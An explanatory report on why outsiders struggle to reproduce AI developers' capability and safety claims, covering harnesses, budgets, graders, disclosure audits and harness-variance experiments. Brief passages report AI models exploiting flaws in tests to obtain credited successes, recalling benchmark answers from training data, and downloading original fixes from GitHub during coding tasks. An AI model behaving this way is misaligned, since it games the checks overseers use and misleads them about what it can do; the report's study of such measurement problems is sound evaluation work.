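# Reproducing AI developers' capability and safety claims when the tools and harnesses are withheld

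## What an AI test score depends on, and why outsiders repeat the test

AI developers test their models before release and publish the results, usually as scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding which answers count. Developers release each model with a system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, containing these scores and their safety findings. Readers find capability claims there, such as that a model fixes 80% of a set of software bugs, and safety claims that a model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release.

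Outsiders used to be able to check a score fairly simply, by putting questions to the model and comparing its answers with a key. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how models now use tools, keep track of information over many steps and act inside a larger workflow, so the result also depends on the software around them. This software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, consists of prompts, tools, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. When developers keep it private, as they often do, even an outsider with full access to the model lacks part of what they tested.

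### One task, from prompt to grade

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, is a convenient example because its tasks and tests are public. It has 500 problems taken from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. One problem, pylint-4551, concerns a program that draws diagrams of code. A user complained that the program ignored type hints, which are notes Python programmers write to declare what kind of value a variable holds.

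The harness first assembles a prompt. Epoch AI, a research institute that benchmarks many developers' models, describes one such setup in *SWE-bench Verified*. The prompt contains the issue text, the repository, the available tools, the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and an instruction to leave the project's tests alone. The model responds with an action, such as a shell command that searches for a file. The harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action. Epoch's harness simply repeats these steps until the model submits its change or the budget runs out.

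The grader then checks the model's code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of tests for each problem, both hidden from the model. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group pass on the original code and should still pass afterward, so they catch changes that break something else. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial and its complete record a transcript, and its engineers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

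A score is therefore a function of at least four things, S(M, H, B, G):

- M is the model, in an exact version.
- H is the harness, including its tools and settings.
- B is the budget: the tokens, steps, attempts, time and money allowed for each task.
- G is the grader, the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

S is the average share of tasks solved over many trials, and the published figure estimates it from a few. The difference between two scores, S(M₁, H₁, B₁, G₁) − S(M₂, H₂, B₂, G₂), is a difference between models only if H, B and G are the same in both.

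The harness, the budget and the grader can each change a result while the model stays the same. The harness affects even question-and-answer tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch analysis in which one model scored from 74 to 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, depending on the configuration. OpenAI cites tests of the budget's effect by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. The grader mattered more in another of OpenAI's examples. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13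 hours to about 6 after reviewers threw out the successes that the model had obtained by exploiting flaws in the tests.

The score also depends on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six allocations of computing resources, because a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The notation has no letter for the computer, so it is simplest to count it under H.

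A launch table usually has a column for each model and a row for each benchmark, so the only term it shows is the model, M. The other terms appear in a footnote or an appendix, if at all. The test can also change between releases while the benchmark's name stays the same. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified over successive releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a planning tool. It tested Claude 4 on all 500, without that tool and with reasoning switched off. For Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged 5, at maximum reasoning effort. These details were not secret, but a reader who treats the scores as one series is comparing results from different tests.

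### Rerun, reproduction and replication

"Repeating the test" can mean several things, and people use the terms for them inconsistently. This report uses the following definitions. A *rerun* repeats the test with the same model, harness, settings and tasks. In a *reproduction*, an outside team obtains the published result with the developer's materials. In a *replication*, an outside team tests the same claim with materials it built or chose itself.

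A rerun shows how much the score varies by chance, and a reproduction shows that the developer's materials yield the developer's number. Replication is a harder test of the claim because it tests whether the result holds with a different H or G. A failed replication is also harder to interpret, since the claim may be false or the new harness may be worse than the old one. Outside work on the scores of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, is replication.

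The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, used the last two words the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match the rest of science (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Badges awarded before mid-May 2020 carry the old meanings. ACM's current definitions are close to the ones above, but ACM requires a replicating team to develop its materials "completely independently", while this report's definition also allows the team to use an existing public harness. ACM's older *Artifact Review and Badging* also defines "repeatability", which resembles a rerun but requires the same team.

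Individual authors use the term "reproducibility" more loosely. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) counts confidential inspection of test materials as a way of meeting a reproducibility standard, even if nobody reruns the test. This report classifies such inspection as controlled disclosure rather than reproduction.

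### What a second test can catch

Error is the most common reason to repeat a test. Most outsiders reach a model through an API, a connection to a company's servers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instabilities at the API provider as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models. Errors can also lower a model's score. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers that read "The best answer is A". Once it accepted them, the smaller model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

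Selective reporting is harder to see, because every test may have been run honestly. Suppose a developer tests N versions of equal quality, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the best score, that score will be too high by c·σ on average, where c grows slowly with N and is about 2 for N = 27. Retesting the chosen version removes this bias, because nobody selected the new score for being high.

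On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a model's rating rises as it wins. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many model variants there in private and disclose only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private Meta variants before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

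LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect but not the count of 27. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched pairs, σ is about 6 points and c for 50 versions is about 2.2, which gives a gain of roughly 14 points. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of comparisons, so chance selection alone has little effect. But variants also differ in real quality, and LMArena regards finding the best one as a service to developers and the public, which is true only if the developer then releases the winning variant.

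Meta's mid-size model, Maverick, took second place on LMArena with a rating of 1417, which Meta advertised in its press release. Researchers then noticed in the fine print that the entry was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality" (The Verge, *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). That version was not available to the public. LMArena's operators said in a statement, reprinted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customization clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

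The fall in rank overstates the fall in quality, because the scores of neighbouring models often differ only marginally, as The Decoder notes. Some of the experimental version's appeal was presentation, because it dropped from second to fifth once LMArena corrected for length and formatting. Meta broke no explicit rule, according to The Verge, but M had changed under almost the same name while H, B and G stayed the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena could settle the matter within days because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could run it.

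The company that profits from the score also picks H, B and G and decides what to publish. Its interest in the outcome can push scores up, but for a safety claim it can push them down, because a weak harness or a small budget makes a model look less dangerous. OpenAI itself calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure (elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance). The same benchmark can support both safety claims and marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) ties a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own to the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety framework, and similar coding scores appear in OpenAI's launch announcements.

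### Are the weightiest claims the hardest to check?

Vishwarupe and colleagues, four computer scientists at Oxford, write that "the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible", a pattern they call an *evidential inversion*. They argue that in most of machine learning, the more important a claim is, the stronger the expectation that others can rerun the work. A claim that a leading model is safe enough to release matters more than a benchmark score because governments and customers act on it. But the prompts and harnesses behind that claim may be dangerous to publish, so the developer publishes only a summary.

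They rank five kinds of result from most to least reproducible. The first is a standard image-recognition result, for which the code, model and test set are all available. They rate reproducibility as moderate for a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, low for the rate at which a model passes a safety benchmark, minimal for a summary of attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and "near zero" for a system card's conclusion on systemic risk.

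The Oxford team asserts this ladder, in which weightier claims are less reproducible, but did not measure it. They drew no sample of published claims and gave no protocol for scoring consequence or reproducibility. For support, they cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100. But the index grades companies rather than individual claims, so a low average doesn't show whether weightier claims are harder to check. They also cite research showing that success rates of attacks on different models are often not comparable. That research bears on whether safety tests are valid, but not on whether weightier claims are less reproducible.

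Some placements on the ladder are also doubtful. MMLU needs hardly any harness, so using it as the example makes capability claims look easier to reproduce than many of them are. A coding score that depends on a private harness is also an ordinary capability claim, and it is much harder to reproduce. Near the top of the ladder, the team's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report, but the UK AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently, so there is more outside evidence than "near zero" suggests.

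The mechanism is still plausible, because dangerous test material and high stakes tend to go together. To measure the pattern, researchers would need to sample claims from system cards, have one group of raters score the stakes, and have another record whether the model version, harness, budget and grader are available. The team's remedy, three tiers of disclosure for conference papers, doesn't depend on what they would find.

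### A flawed test can repeat perfectly

Even if an outsider obtains everything needed to repeat the test and gets exactly the published score, that score may still be a poor measure of ability, because the repeat uses the same grader, with the same faults.

In the type-hints problem, for example, the programmer who wrote the original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. The issue doesn't mention this function, so a model that solves the problem without creating it fails before the tests check what its code does. It will fail the same way on every rerun.

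OpenAI found many such cases in its February 2026 audit, which covered the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, as in the example above. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once. Another 5.1% had assorted defects.

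That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. If no model could pass the faulty ones, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

Models did pass some of them, which OpenAI attributes to contamination, meaning that the tasks or their answers were in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could recite the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for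 at least some tasks. Rerunning the test can't reveal contamination, because the model can recall the answer just as well the second time.

OpenAI looked only at problems a model tended to fail, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR took code changes that several models had already produced in Epoch's runs and asked four people who maintain three of the projects whether they would accept them. They would have rejected many of the changes that passed the tests. The sample is small, 95 of the 500 issues, but it shows that the automatic grader also makes errors in the models' favour.

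In February OpenAI advised developers to move to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. By July its staff had audited that one as well, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Finding faults like these requires access to the tasks and the grader. Someone had to open the test file to find the `get_annotation` problem, because rerunning the test would not have revealed it from the score.

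## Listing what a report discloses and what it withholds

An outsider can repeat a run or inspect a grader only if the developer has published enough about them. Checking a claim therefore starts with listing what the report discloses and what it withholds. This requires no access to the model and shows which kind of check is possible. If the harness, settings and tasks are all public, an outsider can attempt a reproduction. If the tasks are public but the harness is not, an outsider can attempt only a replication. If the tasks are private too, the outsider must find a different test of the same claim or ask for confidential access.

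### Making the inventory

The list should start with the claim, written as a single sentence that could turn out to be false. For example, "an average partial score of 72.6% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, release of 8 August 2026" can be tested, but "the best model for computer use" can't, because it doesn't specify a test. The sentence should keep qualifiers such as "offline" and "partial" exactly as the developer wrote them, even if their meaning is unclear at first. For a safety claim, it should also include any danger threshold the developer gives and the result that would have crossed it.

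Then go through these ten items and mark each one disclosed, partial or absent.

| Item | What to write down | Example of a partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and the date of the run | A product name |
| Task set and subset | Release number and number of tasks | "The test set" |
| Harness version | Name, version and software environment | "Our internal harness" |
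| Tools | Every function the model could call | "With tools" |
| System prompt | The full text | A summary of it |
| Stopping rule | What ends an attempt, such as a limit on steps | "A generous limit" |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, attempts per task and how they combine into a score | "Greedy decoding" |
| Budget | Tokens, time and money allowed, and how much the runs used | Time alone |
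| Grader | Version, and which model grades if a model does | "The official metric" |
| Failure counts | Number of failures by cause | A few sample errors |

A reader can mark an item absent only after checking the launch post, the system card, and the benchmark's own paper and code, including the footnotes. The launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, has 17 footnotes, and several change the meaning of a score. One reprints instructions that OpenAI added to the prompt for a coding benchmark, such as an instruction to avoid creating excessive test files. According to another, the scores listed under "Claude Fable" on two tests come from Mythos, a version of that Anthropic model with fewer safeguards.

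On a set of recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the table shows 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a third footnote, the 5.5% is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 7 times Sol's first score and about 3.4 times its second.

Reasoning effort belongs among the sampling settings because many current models let the user choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, checks for reasoning effort separately from whether reasoning was on. It also checks for the tools, harness, prompting strategy, any use of multiple agents, access method and temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

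### Deciding what counts as disclosed

Two people filling in the inventory for the same report will often disagree about what counts as partial disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) wrote rules for such cases in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had spent an afternoon on two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The reports used different harnesses, and the maintainers of the official harness had changed its version label in the meantime. After reading both reports and the benchmark's repository, the researchers still couldn't decide which score to cite.

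Their scheme groups the details of a run into five fields:

- *Benchmark identity* covers the release, the subset and the grader.
- *Harness specification* covers the harness version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment.
- *Inference settings* cover the model, the engine that runs it, the sampling method, the number of attempts and the date.
- *Cost reporting* covers tokens, tool calls, time and money.
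- *Failure breakdown* covers how many attempts failed and why.

An auditor gives each field a value d of 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed). The overall score is the unweighted average over the n fields that apply, D = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n. A score of 1 means that a competent reader could attempt a faithful repeat, whether or not the experiment was any good.

The most technical rule concerns the software environment. Agent tests usually run in a container, a packaged copy of an operating system with the programs and files the test needs. A *tag* is a label for the package, such as "latest", and its maintainer can later attach the same label to a different package. Someone who downloads by tag may therefore get a different environment from the original, without warning. A *digest* is a long number computed from the package's contents, so any change to the contents produces a different digest.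 Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore count a tag as partial and a digest as disclosed.

A company can point an API model name at a new version without announcing it, so two evaluations of "gpt-4o" run six months apart may have used different models. The scheme includes the date of the run so that readers can compare it with the company's list of changes, if there is one.

"Greedy decoding" alone counts as partial disclosure. It means that the model always takes its most probable next token, but it leaves out how the engine handles the end of an answer, which varies between engines, whether a cap on tokens can cut an attempt short, and whether the score comes from one attempt or the best of many. "We evaluated on the test set" is also partial without the number of tasks. A report gets full marks on failures only if it names categories, gives a count for each, and links failures to tasks, rather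 than just describing typical mistakes in a paragraph.

### What the twelve papers disclosed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied the scheme to eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, OSWorld and GAIA, and to four that introduced static question-and-answer or short coding tests.

| Field | Agent papers (8) | Static papers (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
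| Harness specification | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost reporting | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers disclosed what its runs cost or gave a container digest. The auditors found omissions but no false statements, so they would rather have harnesses record these details automatically than rely on peer reviewers to ask for them.

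They also describe five problems that kept recurring:

- *Harness drift*: papers report scores on the same benchmark from different harnesses and don't identify which versions they used.
- *Silent subsetting*: a paper presents results from some of the tasks as if they covered the whole benchmark. Cost is the usual motive, since running all 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench with an agent can cost thousands of dollars per model.
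- *Decoding underspecification*: a paper names the sampling method but not the engine, the token cap or the number of attempts.
- *Cost invisibility*: a reader can't tell a score from one attempt from a score that took the best of a thousand.
- *Grader opacity*: a paper describes the grader but not its version, although small changes to a grader can move scores.

The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 comes from the identity, cost and failure fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which only agent papers have, lowers the agent average, but it raises it. The harness field averages 0.44, and without it the agent papers would average 0.36 instead of 0.38.

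Two of the scores also look inconsistent. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, received full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used in training. The SWE-bench paper also reports training compute but received zero because it omits the cost of the test runs. For inference settings, AgentBench received full marks for stating the sampling method and the number of attempts, but SWE-bench received only half marks for stating the same two details. If MBPP lost its cost point and SWE-bench gained half a point for inference settings, the gap between the averages would shrink, leaving them at about 0.39 and 0.59.

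One auditor scored the papers in a single pass. Two of them, OSWorld and MLE-bench, could not be converted to a readable web page, so the auditor scored them from the abstract and the code repository, and their scores of 0.30 may be too low. The researchers acknowledge that twelve papers are too few to describe the field. The audit also covered only papers that introduce benchmarks, not company announcements of scores on someone else's benchmark. This is the bigger limitation for anyone checking a developer, because a company making such an announcement has different reasons to disclose or withhold information.

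### What developers' own reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares each chemical and biological test with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three authors helped write. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one card, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and 7 were met by none. Any single test met far fewer criteria than the three cards combined. The best-documented test in the Gemini card at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Opus card met 11 of 23.

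The major omissions include a full account of elicitation, so an outsider can't judge whether a low score reflects the model's ability or a weak attempt to test it. No card gives an example question. Anthropic's card reports a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, but a reader can't tell whether they ask for facts that are easy to look up or for planning that would help an attacker. No card specifies which results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

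A test's format can hide a difference between models, as one of their examples shows. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and the recommendation came after the card, so the company broke no rule. But a reader of the card would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. An inventory would record "one answer per question" and prompt the reader to ask how the models score in the harder format.

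Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available, so the average card was probably worse. Two analysts scored most tests separately before the group settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before publication. The comparison is now more than a year old, and the team had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for tests of dangerous knowledge, but ordinary capability scores are rarely reproducible either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had published its code and prompts. Twelve companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts for them. Four reported pre-release risk tests when they released the model, and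 only IBM's were reproducible. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not check for contamination.

The index's average fell about 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The paper's abstract gives the 2025 average as 40, but the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also gives a fall of 17 points. Part of the fall comes from changes to the 100 indicators. Only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed, and only 7 prepared their own reports in 2025, compared with 14 the year before. The drop is therefore weak evidence that companies became more secretive, although Wan and colleagues found cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. The finding that two companies published code and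 prompts doesn't depend on the trend, but it describes the flagship models of May 2025.

The largest survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected 101,843 results, by the abstract's count, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database and checked which settings were reported with them. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For most tests, the basic settings were the temperature and the maximum output length. Agent tests also needed the harness, the plan for the run and the run's limits, but the plan and limits were always missing. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and a third party had reported a score. The developers' entries for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, and the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them.

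These figures probably overstate how much developers withhold. Much of the database comes from automatic converters and copies of leaderboards, so a limit printed in a footnote counts as missing if nobody entered it. Epoch AI publishes the token budget for its SWE-bench Verified runs, so a gap of exactly 100% for agent tests suggests that the database misses published limits. The survey is better evidence of how little a reader can find without going back to the original documents.

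In the survey, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Several organizations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of them. Reuel and colleagues apply that threshold to every benchmark without allowing for random variation, so some of those differences may be due to chance, especially on small tests.

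### Reading one score in a launch table

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can complete long office-style tasks using desktop programs and websites. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model scored 72.6%, ahead of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The inventory below covers what the page's text, table and footnotes disclose about the 72.6% score.

| Item | What the launch page gives | Mark |
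|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, in the API as gpt-6-astra; no dated version | Partial |
| Task set and subset | Release v2026.08.08, offline set; no number of tasks | Partial |
| Harness version | Nothing | Absent |
| Tools | Nothing specific to this test | Absent |
| System prompt | A warning that it may differ from ChatGPT's | Absent |
| Stopping rule | Nothing | Absent |
| Sampling settings | The highest score at any reasoning effort; no effort level or number of attempts | Partial |
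| Budget | About 40 minutes per task in a latency simulation; no tokens or cost | Partial |
| Grader | "Partial score"; no grader version | Partial |
| Failure counts | Nothing | Absent |

Five items are partially disclosed and five are absent. Grouped into Moghadasi and Ghaderi's five fields, they score 0.3. Their rule counts any running time as full disclosure of cost, which would raise the score to 0.4, but half credit seems fairer because the 40 minutes come from a simulation. The system card may fill some of the gaps, and a full inventory would include it.

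Other teams' papers supply some of what is missing. *RSIAgent* (2026), which reports an outside team's tests on the same release, gives the offline set as 82 of the benchmark's 108 tasks. It also defines the two ways of scoring. If sᵢ is the credit for task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, then:

- Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N)/N
- Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1)/N

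Partial and binary scoring can give very different results. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7% partial and 27.3% binary on the full set of 108 tasks, averaged over two runs. Reading Astra's 72.6% as "completes 73% of tasks" probably overestimates it by a wide margin, and the launch page doesn't give its binary score.

The missing stopping rule is harder to work around, because an outsider would have to guess which step limit applied to Astra. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that agents take more than 250 steps per task on average. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) refers to an "official 150-step budget", while several of the scores in *NorthCUA Technical Report* come from runs with a 500-step limit. A limit of 150 could end many attempts that a model would finish if allowed 500, although some harnesses pack several actions into one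 step, which makes the limits hard to compare.

A smaller omission is that OpenAI doesn't name the model that did some of the grading for these runs. Model grading accounts for 11.53% of the score in the benchmark's original version. OpenAI also doesn't say how it treated tasks that broke before the model being tested could start. The *RSIAgent* team had one such task and counted it as zero. Each of the 82 tasks is worth up to 1.2 points.

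Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.4 points, or about two tasks. According to a footnote, the benchmark's authors produced the Claude scores under the official settings. OpenAI ran its own models, in its research environment or through its API, and reports the highest score across effort levels, which tends to raise the result. The harness and the budget may therefore differ between the two scores, so readers can't tell from the table which model is better at these tasks. The 6.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to trust because OpenAI ran both models, but OpenAI doesn't confirm on the page that the settings were the same.

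With API access, an outsider could run the 82 offline tasks in a public harness and calculate the partial score. At 40 minutes per task, running them once, one after another, would take about 55 hours. OpenAI publishes the price per token but not how many tokens its runs used, so the outsider would need to run a few trial tasks to estimate the bill. The result would be a replication, because nobody outside OpenAI can rebuild the original setup from the launch page. If the result were 68%, the outsider couldn't tell whether the shortfall from OpenAI's score was due to the step limit, the tools, the reasoning effort or chance.

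## Estimating how much an undisclosed harness could change the score

In the OSWorld 2.0 example, the harness could explain all of the shortfall or none of it. Researchers estimate how much a harness affects the score by changing H in S(M, H, B, G) while keeping the model, budget and grader the same. The differences they found range from too small to detect to 80 points, so an outsider needs to know which conditions produce large differences.

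### Large gaps for the same model

Most available figures on how much a harness changes scores come from leaderboards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the harness alone shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch observed that the harness affected overall performance more than any other choice in the setup.

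They cite even larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a research project that runs agents on nine benchmarks. HAL tested models on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, SWE-Agent, which is designed for software work, and HAL Generalist, which is designed for many kinds of task. OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in HAL Generalist than in SWE-Agent. The table shows some of the other comparisons.

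| Benchmark | Model | Harnesses | Scores | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Agent / HAL Generalist | 68% / 34% | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium effort | SWE-Agent / HAL Generalist | 46% / 12% | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | xAI's own / SWE-agent | 72–75% / 58.6% | 13–16 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code / SEAL, the benchmark's standard harness | 55.4% / 45.9% | 9.5 |
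| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4, high effort | After / before automatic tuning of the harness | 77.0% / 69.7% | 7.3 |

The Grok 4 case comes closest to the problem of checking a developer's claim. Someone who tested the model in SWE-agent would have measured a score at least 13 points below the scores from xAI's own harness, and might have concluded that xAI had exaggerated.

On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models were 4.9 points apart in the standard harness, about half of Opus 4.5's gain from switching to Claude Code. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaderboard data can't show which part of a harness is responsible for a gain. Different teams built these harnesses with different engineering budgets, and the harnesses differ in many ways at once.

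### Splitting the variance between model and harness

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment to test what they call the *Binding Constraint Thesis*, which holds that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often causes at least as much variation in scores as the model does. Their reasoning comes from control theory. At each step a model receives only the context that the harness assembles, and it keeps information from earlier steps only if the harness puts it back into that context. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines whether an error message reaches the model and whether the model gets another try.

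With the budget and the grader fixed, the score depends only on M and H. The researchers define two variances:

- HV(M) = Var_H[S(M, H)] is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses.
- MV(H) = Var_M[S(M, H)] is the variance of different models' scores within one harness.

If every model runs in every harness, the total variance splits into three terms:

Var[S] = Var_M[mean of S over H] + Var_H[mean of S over M] + interaction

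The first term is the effect of the model, averaged over harnesses, and the second is the effect of the harness, averaged over models. The interaction is the remaining variation, which arises because a harness helps some models more than others. If it were zero, changing the harness would shift every model's score by the same amount and leave their ranking the same.

The experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. Each of three models ran twice in each of three harnesses, with at most 50 steps per task. The minimal harness, H₁, did not retry, check results or compress long contexts. H₂ compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. H₃ also made the model check itself at each step, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

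| Model | H₁ (minimal) | H₂ (improved) | H₃ (full) | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |
| Highest minus lowest | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

HV averaged 18.48 squared points and MV averaged 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include the interaction, so the ratio does not compare the harness and model terms alone. Applying the three-term formula to the nine scores gives 16.67 for the harness (about 88% of the total), 0.56 for the model (about 3%) and 1.81 for the interaction (about 9%).

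The numbers are so lopsided partly because of the study's design. The researchers chose models that sat close together on a public leaderboard, which keeps the model term small regardless of the harnesses' effect. They also made H₁ deliberately bare, whereas a developer's private harness probably has at least some retries or checks. The gains from H₂ to H₃ were 9.0, 5.0 and 1.5 points. The researchers don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 would hold elsewhere.

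They also count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swap ranks between two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one extra success in 200 attempts.

### Comparing a harness change with a rerun

A half-point lead could easily disappear if the researchers ran the same test again. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) examine whether changing the harness alters the results more than rerunning the same one does. They ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers use at work, and reran every model in at least one of them.

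The harnesses differ considerably. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, the command line, and never shortens the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, send long system prompts, and summarize the conversation when it grows too long. Liu and Han held the versions constant and aligned the step limit, network access, and the point at which summarizing begins. They left almost all other settings at their defaults.

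Liu and Han took their main tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which human annotators expected to take more than an hour. Four models also attempted 447 of the remaining tasks, of which 445 could be scored. The models had no internet access because, in early runs with access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs. If a developer doesn't disclose whether its coding harness had internet access, a reader can't tell whether the model solved the problems or looked up the answers.

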